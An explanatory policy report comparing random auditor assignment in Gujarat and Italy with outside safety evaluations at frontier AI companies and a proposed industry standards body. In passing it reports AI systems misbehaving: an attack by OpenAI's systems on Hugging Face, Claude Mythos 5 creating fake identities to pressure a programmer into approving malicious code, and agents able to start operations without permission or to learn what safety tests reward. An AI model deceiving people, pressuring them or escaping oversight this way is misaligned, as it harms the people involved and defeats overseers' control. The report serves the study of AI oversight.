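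Italy's reform is a better test of assignment alone. In 2011 the country stopped letting mayors choose their towns' financial auditors and began assigning auditors at random. According to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, each town switched when its current auditor's term ended, while the other reforms in the same austerity package took effect at once. Researchers could therefore compare towns that had switched with those that had not yet switched.

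*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) reports that towns with randomly assigned auditors ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, mostly because they raised more in tax. The effect was larger where mayors had been most likely to have influence over their auditors. It was also larger where the auditors had more expertise, so a lottery could do harm if it replaced a knowledgeable auditor with one who knew little.

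### Would it work elsewhere?

The direction of the result is unsurprising, but the size of the problem was not obvious. One blogger, gulzar05 (2015), thought the result too obvious to need an expensive trial, arguing that almost anything would have beaten the old system and that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small building works. But if everyone knows that companies shouldn't pick their own auditors, it is odd that so many safety programmes still let them.

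A more serious limit is that the auditors in Gujarat reported to a regulator that could shut a plant down. In the year before the trial, about 10% of the plants had their water or power cut off at least once. If companies face no penalty, better audits might make reports more honest without changing the companies' behaviour.

Back-checks also need something two people can measure in the same way. The second team in Gujarat used the same method at the same pipe, so a large, repeated difference was hard to excuse. If two assessors disagree about whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate, both may be honest, and there may be no accepted method for deciding who is right. A back-check could still establish whether the first assessor ran the reported tests and got the reported results.

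Random assignment is also easier when the work is routine. Most of the plants were textile factories, and one competent team could sample their wastewater about as well as another. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing.

The trial lasted only two years, which may be too short for people to learn how to cheat the new system. The researchers say that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors. Changing how auditors are chosen also doesn't help when a plant files no audit. Roughly 30% of the plants filed none in a given year under either system, some because they said the rule didn't apply to them.

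### Lenient auditors in other industries

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 inspections of working conditions at factories in 66 countries. One large audit firm did all the inspections, so differences between audit firms can't explain the results. The study also compared each factory with itself over time.

Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer did (about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5). They reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had inspected the factory before. That person may have become friendly with the managers, or may have kept looking for the same problems as last time. Teams with more training in auditing skills and teams that included women found more violations.

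The 8% can't be compared directly with Gujarat's 80% because they measure different things. Short and colleagues had no back-checks, so they could count only the violations that auditors reported. Auditors paid by the buyer may also be lenient, since some buyers would rather not know about violations. The study also didn't randomly assign who paid.

Short and colleagues' results show that money isn't the only source of leniency. A central pool wouldn't stop an auditor from growing too comfortable with a factory, but changing the people on the team might. They also cite studies in which auditors were more lenient when they faced more competition or hoped to sell the client other services.

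### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the new system in 2012, but the High Court had created the audits and had to agree to any changes. The reform began in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither plants nor board officials can choose them. Plants pay a fixed fee.

| | Before the reform | In the trial | Since 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria? | The government | The government | The government |
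| Who picks the assessor? | The plant | The researchers, at random | Software, at random |
| Who pays? | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed rate | The plant, at a fixed rate |
| What access? | Three planned visits a year | The same, plus surprise back-checks | Site visits, with no back-checks as of 2019 |
| Who controls publication? | The plant and the board get the report | The plant and the board get the report | The plant uploads the report to the board's system |
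| What follows a bad finding? | The board can fine or close the plant, but made little use of audits | The same powers, with better information | The same powers |

The lack of back-checks is a serious gap. 3ie found that in 2019 officials were still checking the auditors' reports at their desks, where they could not tell an invented reading of 140 from a real one. A former official said the board had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie thought that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain the delay. The trial did not test the reform without back-checks, so we don't know from it how well that version works.

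Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar systems but did not adopt them. In August 2025 the national government issued rules for environmental audits across India. According to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, the rules provide for assigning auditors at random and are meant to supplement the regulators' own monitoring. In June 2026 the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, said that audits were now mandatory for companies with environmental permits, as *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026) reports.

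Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and a lack of transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that a government-appointed agency will certify the auditors and monitor their performance. If the agency only reads their reports, it will miss the same problems that Gujarat's board missed.

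## Outside evaluators at the frontier AI companies

The leading AI companies have much more freedom over outside assessments than a factory in Gujarat, which cannot choose its own pollution auditor. In most cases the AI company decides whether to have an assessment, whom to invite, and what the assessors may see and publish. The company being assessed is therefore also the host body.

Outsiders also do only a minority of the evaluations. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models, and found that 68% were internal. Outsiders did the other 166 or so, and some of them get money from the developers they evaluate.

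Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these assessors often get limited access, information and time. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests come too late, because a model can do damage inside the company before anyone outside uses it. The danger also depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The problem arose early in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

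After that attack, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access inside the company.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports under terms that let the company veto publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes one such review, in which the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. But the veto makes even this record hard to interpret, because readers would not see a review that the company had blocked.

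METR got better terms for its next project, on how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The company could redact any non-public information, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The equivalent of two and a half people worked full time, for a total of about 28 person-weeks, compared with the roughly 80 that an INPO team of 20 spends preparing for and visiting one nuclear plant. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free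 tokens, the units in which companies measure use of a model, and METR used most of them to analyse data.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The six team members had company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). By then the acceleration study had only two weeks left. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

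METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR also guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

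METR published the study on 5 November, a week after the work ended. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny reports that METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Readers can see from the list what kinds of evidence are missing, but they still have to take METR's word for the conclusion.

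Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. Midway through the work, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic could therefore remove a question after the work had begun. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the removal doesn't show that the company was hiding a bad result.

METR disclosed its own conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

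The arrangement did leave METR room to disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An earlier review, by METR (2026), was more critical. It found that another Anthropic risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a survey about model use, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and questions.

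### Keeping the company's goodwill

Early in 2026 METR ran a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies provided their most capable internal models, along with the models' raw reasoning, and had no right to approve the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the agents could plausibly have started small operations of this kind but could not have made them very hard to stop.

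METR is unusually frank in the report about the compromises it made. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR objected to redactions only when they seemed important. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but says it made some of these choices to protect its working relationships.

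An assessor might therefore go easy on a company for reasons besides money. METR has to worry about losing access, much as an audit firm worries about losing a client's fees. METR noted in its November study that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

### Narrower access at OpenAI

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first four embedded assessors.

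Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating by models. They will see a handful of models, at least one internal-only, along with selected tests and records. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says this is not "employee-like" access.

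The most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, although it otherwise controls what its report says, subject to redactions. If it found a serious problem in one of these models, the public would not learn of it from the report, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would, because it gets the complete findings. This is a useful safeguard if the committee acts on what it learns. INPO, for example, made more progress at Peach Bottom once it went past the executives to the company's board.

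Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that the pilots fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read the company's internal chat and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who hasn't been approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage the people an assessor most needs to hear from. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

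Apollo and OpenAI soon disagreed about the scope of Apollo's pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had announced that six people would spend four months examining whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. By 4 December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was saying that OpenAI had reduced this to "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI calls that a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right, but they know about the dispute, partly because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work in public.

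| | METR's acceleration study at Anthropic | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria? | No outside standard; Anthropic dropped one planned check | No outside standard; the pilot examines OpenAI's own tests |
| Who picks the assessor? | Anthropic invites METR | OpenAI invites Transluce and approves its staff |
| Who pays? | No payment from Anthropic, apart from free tokens | No payment from OpenAI, which covers computing and workspace |
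| What access? | Internal data and about 15 interviews | A handful of models and selected tests and records |
| Who controls publication? | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | Transluce, after redactions and only for released models |
| What follows a bad finding? | Public criticism; no set penalty | The board's committee gets the full report; no set penalty |

### What the evaluators asked for

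On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that assess AI, published the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio. Some signatories would do the work it calls for, so the letter partly reflects their own interests.

Four days later, OpenAI published its principles for outside assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants different assessors to examine different parts of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing a risk adequately. The table compares the letter with these principles and, where they apply, the terms of Transluce's pilot.

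| | The open letter | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | AI companies do not own or govern the assessor or have other significant business with it; the assessor has full editorial control | Principles: assessors reach their own conclusions. Pilot: Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI approves its staff |
| Payment | No payment may depend on the findings, and funding must survive an unflattering report | Pilot: no payment |
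| Publication | Findings and evidence are public, after a time-limited redaction process for a few listed reasons | Principles: companies get time to fix faults and may request redactions. Pilot: redactions can cover any non-public information |
| Access | The same as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments | Principles: partial ("grey box") access for testing safeguards. Pilot: selected models and records |

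OpenAI's pilot has stricter payment rules than the letter, which lets a company pay its assessor as long as the amount doesn't depend on the findings. That condition is weak protection by itself. Auditors in Gujarat went easy on factories because they wanted to be hired again the next year, regardless of the fee for the current report. The letter partly addresses this problem by calling for funding that an assessor could count on even after criticising a company.

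The letter and OpenAI's agreement with Transluce differ more on redaction. The letter would allow redaction only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. The agreement also allows it for "other non-public information", which could describe almost everything an embedded evaluator sees.

### Why the companies limit access and publication

Some secrecy protects the public. A detailed description of a company's safeguards could help someone bypass them, and publishing an attack that still works is dangerous. Anthropic also wants to prevent its competitors from learning commercially sensitive facts about computing power and training.

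Assessors sometimes agree with a company about what to withhold. METR (2026) reviewed five redactions in Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might engage in sabotage. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR had minor objections to two of the labels, but thought that disclosing any of the five passages would have done the company some harm without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk.

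The November redactions are harder to judge. Anthropic said they would keep other developers from moving faster. That would protect its commercial lead, but it could also benefit anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. Outsiders can't tell which purpose mattered more to Anthropic.

Giving a company time to fix a weakness is a good reason to delay publication, but not to keep the weakness secret permanently. Once the company has fixed it, the assessor should usually be able to describe it at least in general terms.

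Assessors also need to keep their private tests confidential, because a developer that sees the questions could train a model to pass. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) therefore argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* for arrangements that protect the privacy of both sides.

### Government testers

Two government bodies also test frontier models: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Department of Commerce, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Companies don't pay them, and government staff can bring security expertise that few private assessors have. But OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described the company's arrangements with them as voluntary, so the two bodies resembled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission more in expertise than in power.

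Their work can still lead companies to fix flaws. CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and built an attack that got past its protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). According to the same account, the UK institute has been testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse weekly since May 2025, with access to non-public tools. OpenAI supplied this account, and a company is more likely to publicise a quick repair than a slow one.

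A test like CAISI's has a clear result, because an attack either works or doesn't. Establishing that a company's whole safety argument is sound is much harder. Testing also carries risks. In one of the UK institute's tests in 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to press a real programmer to approve malicious code. Bot Mutiny reports that the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

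The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as giving governments an understanding of how safe these systems are. That could make its work valuable even if the public never sees the findings. But a minister who learns of a problem can act on it only if some law or agreement allows it.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The AI companies already have an industry-led body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Representatives of the member companies sit on its board. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), the Forum's AI Safety Fund pays for research, and the Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, ran the fund at first.

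In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum (2025) published a report on how its members use outside assessors. It distinguishes three purposes.

In a confirmatory assessment, the assessor checks the company's own work. If a company reports that its model cannot quite do AI research on its own, the assessor might repeat the tests to see whether the results hold, or ask whether the tests measure research ability. In a broader review, the assessor would ask whether the company's conclusion follows from its evidence.

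In a robustness assessment, the assessor uses different methods from the company's. It might give the model research tasks that the company had not thought of, or try to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards. This can reveal dangers that the company's tests leave out and that a confirmatory assessor, working within the company's framework, may miss.

The third purpose is to give the company extra people or specialist knowledge, for example in biology. This can improve the company's work, but outsiders learn less from it because the assessor is helping to do the assessment instead of checking it.

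The Frontier Model Forum leaves the choice to the developer, who may engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". A model close to a dangerous threshold might need more than one kind of assessment. This flexibility is reasonable while the methods are new, and the Forum points out that few organisations can do this work well and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards. But it also means that the company with the most to lose from an assessment decides whether one is appropriate.

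The Forum describes its members' practices but does not prescribe standards, and it does not appear to host assessments. INPO sends its own inspectors to every nuclear plant, whereas the Forum's members can negotiate their own terms with each assessor.

### Four levels of assurance

Anyone judging an outside assessment of an AI company needs to know how much deception it could have withstood. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which range from a time-limited assessment to continuous verification.

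An invented example shows how the evidence might become stronger. A company claims that it monitors every AI agent working inside its systems.

- **AAL-1:** Over a few weeks, an assessor reads the company's documents, interviews some staff and tests the monitor on a sample of records that the company provides. The assessor would notice a weak monitor, but probably not a group of agents missing from the records.
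- **AAL-2:** The assessor spends longer, chooses the sample and the interviewees, and compares the monitoring records with other company data, such as bills for computing. Careless omissions should come to light.
- **AAL-3:** The assessor has continuing access to the underlying systems and can inspect them without notice. To hide the missing agents, several teams would have to keep up a consistent false account.
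- **AAL-4:** The assessor also has evidence that the company cannot alter, such as independent measurements of what its computers are doing. Even a determined effort to conceal the agents should fail.

By this measure, OpenAI's six-week pilot with Transluce would probably reach only the first level. METR's study at Anthropic went deeper in some respects, but it relied on data and access that Anthropic granted. Brundage and colleagues thought in January that the top two levels were not yet feasible, so neither project should count as proof that a company is hiding nothing.

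### When access does not become evidence

Better access improves an assessor's judgement but may do little for readers, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). METR saw more at Anthropic than most outsiders had, yet could publish only a minority of its most informative evidence.

Even full publication would not settle every question. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". An accountant can compare a company's accounts with settled rules, but no such method exists for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model may score well on a safety test because it is safe, or because its training taught it what the test rewards.

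Cotra's argument makes publication more important. If experts agreed on the right test, a trusted assessor could perhaps report only a pass or fail. Without an agreed test, other researchers need to see the evidence, because the assessor may have misinterpreted it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

### Do companies act on the findings?

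The largest attempt to find out is Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November by Stephen Casper and three colleagues. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers then narrowed these down:

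- 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could point to a safety hazard under the companies' own published frameworks.
- 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.
- For 154 of those 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented in public.

A response counted only if it was a definite action, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings had such a response. The researchers also found some uptake in public policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

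The true share of serious findings without a response could be well below 86%, because a company might fix a fault without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the outsider who found the fault. But even if companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, they would still have left 77 of the 179 (43%) without a response.

An outside assessment is supposed to free the public from relying on the company's word, but the public has to rely on it again when no outsider checks the company's fixes. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in how the company monitored its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this.

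It can also be hard to tell what caused a change. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has delayed its next large training run until at least January 2027. This came a month after METR's study of acceleration, which may have contributed. But Cotra notes that Anthropic had already slowed some of its training after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved, so the delay may have had other causes.

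The Belfer researchers compared AI with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings, repairing faults and checking the repairs. Requiring companies to reply in writing by a deadline would be a modest start. A company could still reject a finding, but it would have to explain why.

### A common fund for assessments

Koivula and Tlaie proposed in July 2025 that the AI companies pay assessors from a shared fund instead of separately. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. Each company might then contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. That is $9.5 million a year at $19 billion of spending and $50 million at $100 billion, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to the audit fees of large American companies.

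An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with input from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, set minimum qualifications, and replace any assessor who had worked with the same company for a fixed period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

The trial in Gujarat gives some support for paying auditors centrally, though only when combined with random assignment and checks on their work. A fund for AI could not easily assign assessors at random, because few organisations have the necessary skills. It could still rotate them, and pay a second team to repeat part of an assessment.

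The fund would help most where an assessor depends on one company's fees. It would do less for METR and Transluce, which already work without company payment and are limited by what they can see and publish. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that assessors need sufficient access as well as money. The contributing companies would therefore have to agree in advance to give access to any assessor the fund sent, on terms no single company could change partway through.

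## The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Each AI company negotiates its own terms with outside evaluators. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that could set common terms. In earlier versions of the plan, a federal agency would have supervised the body, but the three companies now intend to start without federal supervision.

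### How the plan lost its government oversight

Google published the first version of the plan in June. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, which the industry would fund and a federal agency such as the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department would supervise. Google based the idea partly on FINRA and the body that sets reliability rules for the American power grid. Both are private organisations with binding rules, and a government agency can overrule them.

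Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI lab DeepMind, published a personal version of the plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He wants a standards body that would write tests for dangerous abilities and work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to run the tests related to national security. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the companies.

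The companies had a recent reason to want predictable rules. In June, the administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Hassabis's proposal quickly gained support. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, and that David Sacks, the administration's former AI chief, who usually opposes tech regulation, preferred it to direct government control. By 20 July the administration was considering a watchdog of this kind, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The SEC, which supervises FINRA, would have supervised this body too.

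Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for more than the planned standards body. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release.

Neither version got through the White House. Stan reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, citing The Information, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything further.

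The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were in discussions before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate their testing and auditing. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

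OpenAI's confirmation is the strongest evidence that the project exists. The name SAFA, the list of functions and the decision to go ahead without government oversight all come from unnamed sources in The Information's 24 September report, and any of them may have changed since.

### What SAFA would do

According to 李, the working group wants SAFA to:

- support outside testing of models before companies deploy them;
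- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices;
- set the qualifications for outside auditors.

The third item could be the most useful. A company that has promised to test its models for dangerous abilities can keep that promise with an afternoon of testing or with three months of it. A standard could specify which abilities to test for, which version of the model to test and how hard the testers must try.

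The working group had not decided whether SAFA would also test models. CAISI, the government's testing centre, already does some testing, but part of the group doubted it had the resources to keep up and wanted to supplement its tests. Nobody had settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work.

If SAFA employed its own testers, it would resemble INPO, whose inspectors keep their jobs after giving a nuclear plant a bad grade. If it only certified auditors, it would be closer to the oil industry's Center for Offshore Safety, where the company being audited picks the audit firm.

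The table compares the two published proposals with what the press has reported about SAFA.

| | Google's FARO | Hassabis's standards body | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria? | Each developer at first; later the organisation, with federal experts | The body, at first in consultation with the companies | SAFA; no voting rules reported |
| Who picks the assessor? | The developer hires an auditor | The body and federal agencies do the testing, with help from outside auditors | SAFA sets auditors' qualifications; no answer reported on who picks them |
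| Who pays? | The industry | Mostly the industry | No answer reported |
| What access? | A fixed set of documents for auditors | The model, up to 30 days before release | No answer reported |
| Who controls publication? | Audit reports go to the organisation in confidence | Not stated | No answer reported |
| What follows a bad finding? | Time to fix the fault before the report is final; the organisation could enforce its standards | Nothing binding at first; later, no release in the United States | No enforcement powers reported |

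Google's answers are worth a closer look, because they show what one of the three founders considered reasonable in June.

Under Google's proposal, until common standards exist, auditors would check once a year whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework. This is better than no check, since the company could no longer ignore its framework without anyone noticing. But it has the same weakness as the chemical industry's Responsible Care audits, which a company can pass by meeting modest targets it chose for itself. Google does want later audits to assess safety itself.

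The auditors would work only from "predefined, standardized, and focused sets of documents", such as model cards, the summaries that developers publish about their models. Google's reasons are consistency and the protection of trade secrets. An auditor limited to these documents could not discover what they left out. Even the lowest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues define allows for more than this.

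A company would also be able to correct a fault before the auditor finished the report. This is sensible for a security hole. But if the report omits every fault the company fixed in time, readers cannot tell a careful developer from one that needed an auditor to find thirty problems. The report could avoid this by recording both the fault and the repair.

Finally, only FARO would receive the reports. The June plan would also have kept them from the public, but it at least put a federal agency above the people who saw them. Without that agency, under the same confidentiality rule, reports about the companies would go only to a body the companies had set up.

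### The case for going ahead anyway

An industry-led body can move faster than the alternatives. Hassabis wants the tests revised perhaps every quarter. By comparison, the oil industry's fatigue standard appeared three years after the Chemical Safety Board asked for it, and the second edition came nine years after the first.

A private body can also pay for expertise. Google argues that it could offer market salaries, as INPO does, and that its staff could hold the security clearances needed to discuss weapons with government scientists. Kahn reports that the director of CAISI, the government's testing centre, resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had already replaced its first choice because he once worked for Anthropic. If a past job at an AI company disqualifies people from running the centre, many of the best-qualified candidates will work elsewhere.

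The realistic alternative to SAFA in 2026 may have been nothing. The White House had stopped, Congress was slow, and new models kept coming out. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, grants self-regulatory bodies a narrow role of this sort but insists that they cannot replace public oversight.

Supporters can add that voluntary standards give lawmakers something to build on. Lawmakers writing a test for biological risk from scratch would probably write a bad one, but if SAFA's test had been in use for two years, they could look at how it had worked and make it compulsory.

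This argument is right about how standards become law, but weak standards can become law the same way. When the Interior Department turned API's offshore standards into federal rules, it adopted their weaknesses too. SAFA's first standards may also become law, so it matters a good deal who writes them.

### Nothing stops a company from leaving

A stockbroker cannot do business with the public outside FINRA, and a nuclear utility that left INPO would have to satisfy its insurer. There are no reports of a comparable constraint that would keep an AI company in SAFA. A member that disliked a finding could presumably resign and release its model anyway.

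Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs an AI safety nonprofit, made this criticism of Hassabis's essay in July. Kahn quotes him as accepting the pragmatic argument for a voluntary start but demanding a "clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, goes further. It says that standards must be mandatory and come from a government authority, and notes that developers have gone back on safety commitments over the past year.

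Hassabis wants the tests to become compulsory once they are "effective and robust", but he sets no date and doesn't say who would decide when they are. If the body judged its own tests, the companies that fund it would have an interest in how long that took. Making the tests compulsory would also require a law or a regulator, which SAFA's founders have so far failed to get.

The founders could bind themselves in the meantime. The clothing brands in Bangladesh signed a contract that unions could enforce through arbitration, without any new law. Nobody has reported that the AI companies are considering something similar. They would also have to set penalties large enough to deter violations. A former head of enforcement at FINRA has complained that some large brokerages find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than obeying the rules, and the AI companies are much richer than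 most brokerages.

Without government involvement, the plan to coordinate a slowdown could also expose the companies to antitrust complaints, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products, however good their reasons. A federal supervisor could have approved such an agreement and checked that it served safety. Without one, the companies might avoid the agreement for fear of being sued, or make it and leave outsiders unsure of their motive.

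### Who decides what "frontier" means?

On 13 September Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but, according to The Straits Times, disputes who should write the rules, who may take part and "whose interests the rules are protecting". He leads a smaller competitor and would benefit if the leading labs' plan failed, but he raises a fair question.

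The definition of a frontier model determines who has to submit to assessment. Google suggests starting with any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It admits this measure is crude, because a developer with more efficient methods can build an equally dangerous model with less computation. Google would promptly replace it with a measure of what the model can do, such as whether it gives expert-level help with building a weapon. Hassabis would also use tests of ability.

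Either kind of threshold gives the people who set it some room to favor themselves. A low threshold brings in small companies that can't afford compliance staff. A definition that covers only models on sale would leave out those that big companies use internally. Hassabis expects the title "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige, which could become a selling point with large customers. He would exempt startups and academics whose models fall below the threshold, so their burden would be small, but they would miss out on the prestige.

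Hassabis wants developers to work with the body on serious weaknesses found after release. This would be harder for developers of open models, who publish the model itself for anyone to download and run without permission. OpenAI can change ChatGPT for everyone in a day, but a developer of an open model can't repair copies already on other people's computers, and so may be unable to follow a rule that relies on later repairs. The inability to repair those copies is also the best argument for testing open models before release, while developers can still withhold them.

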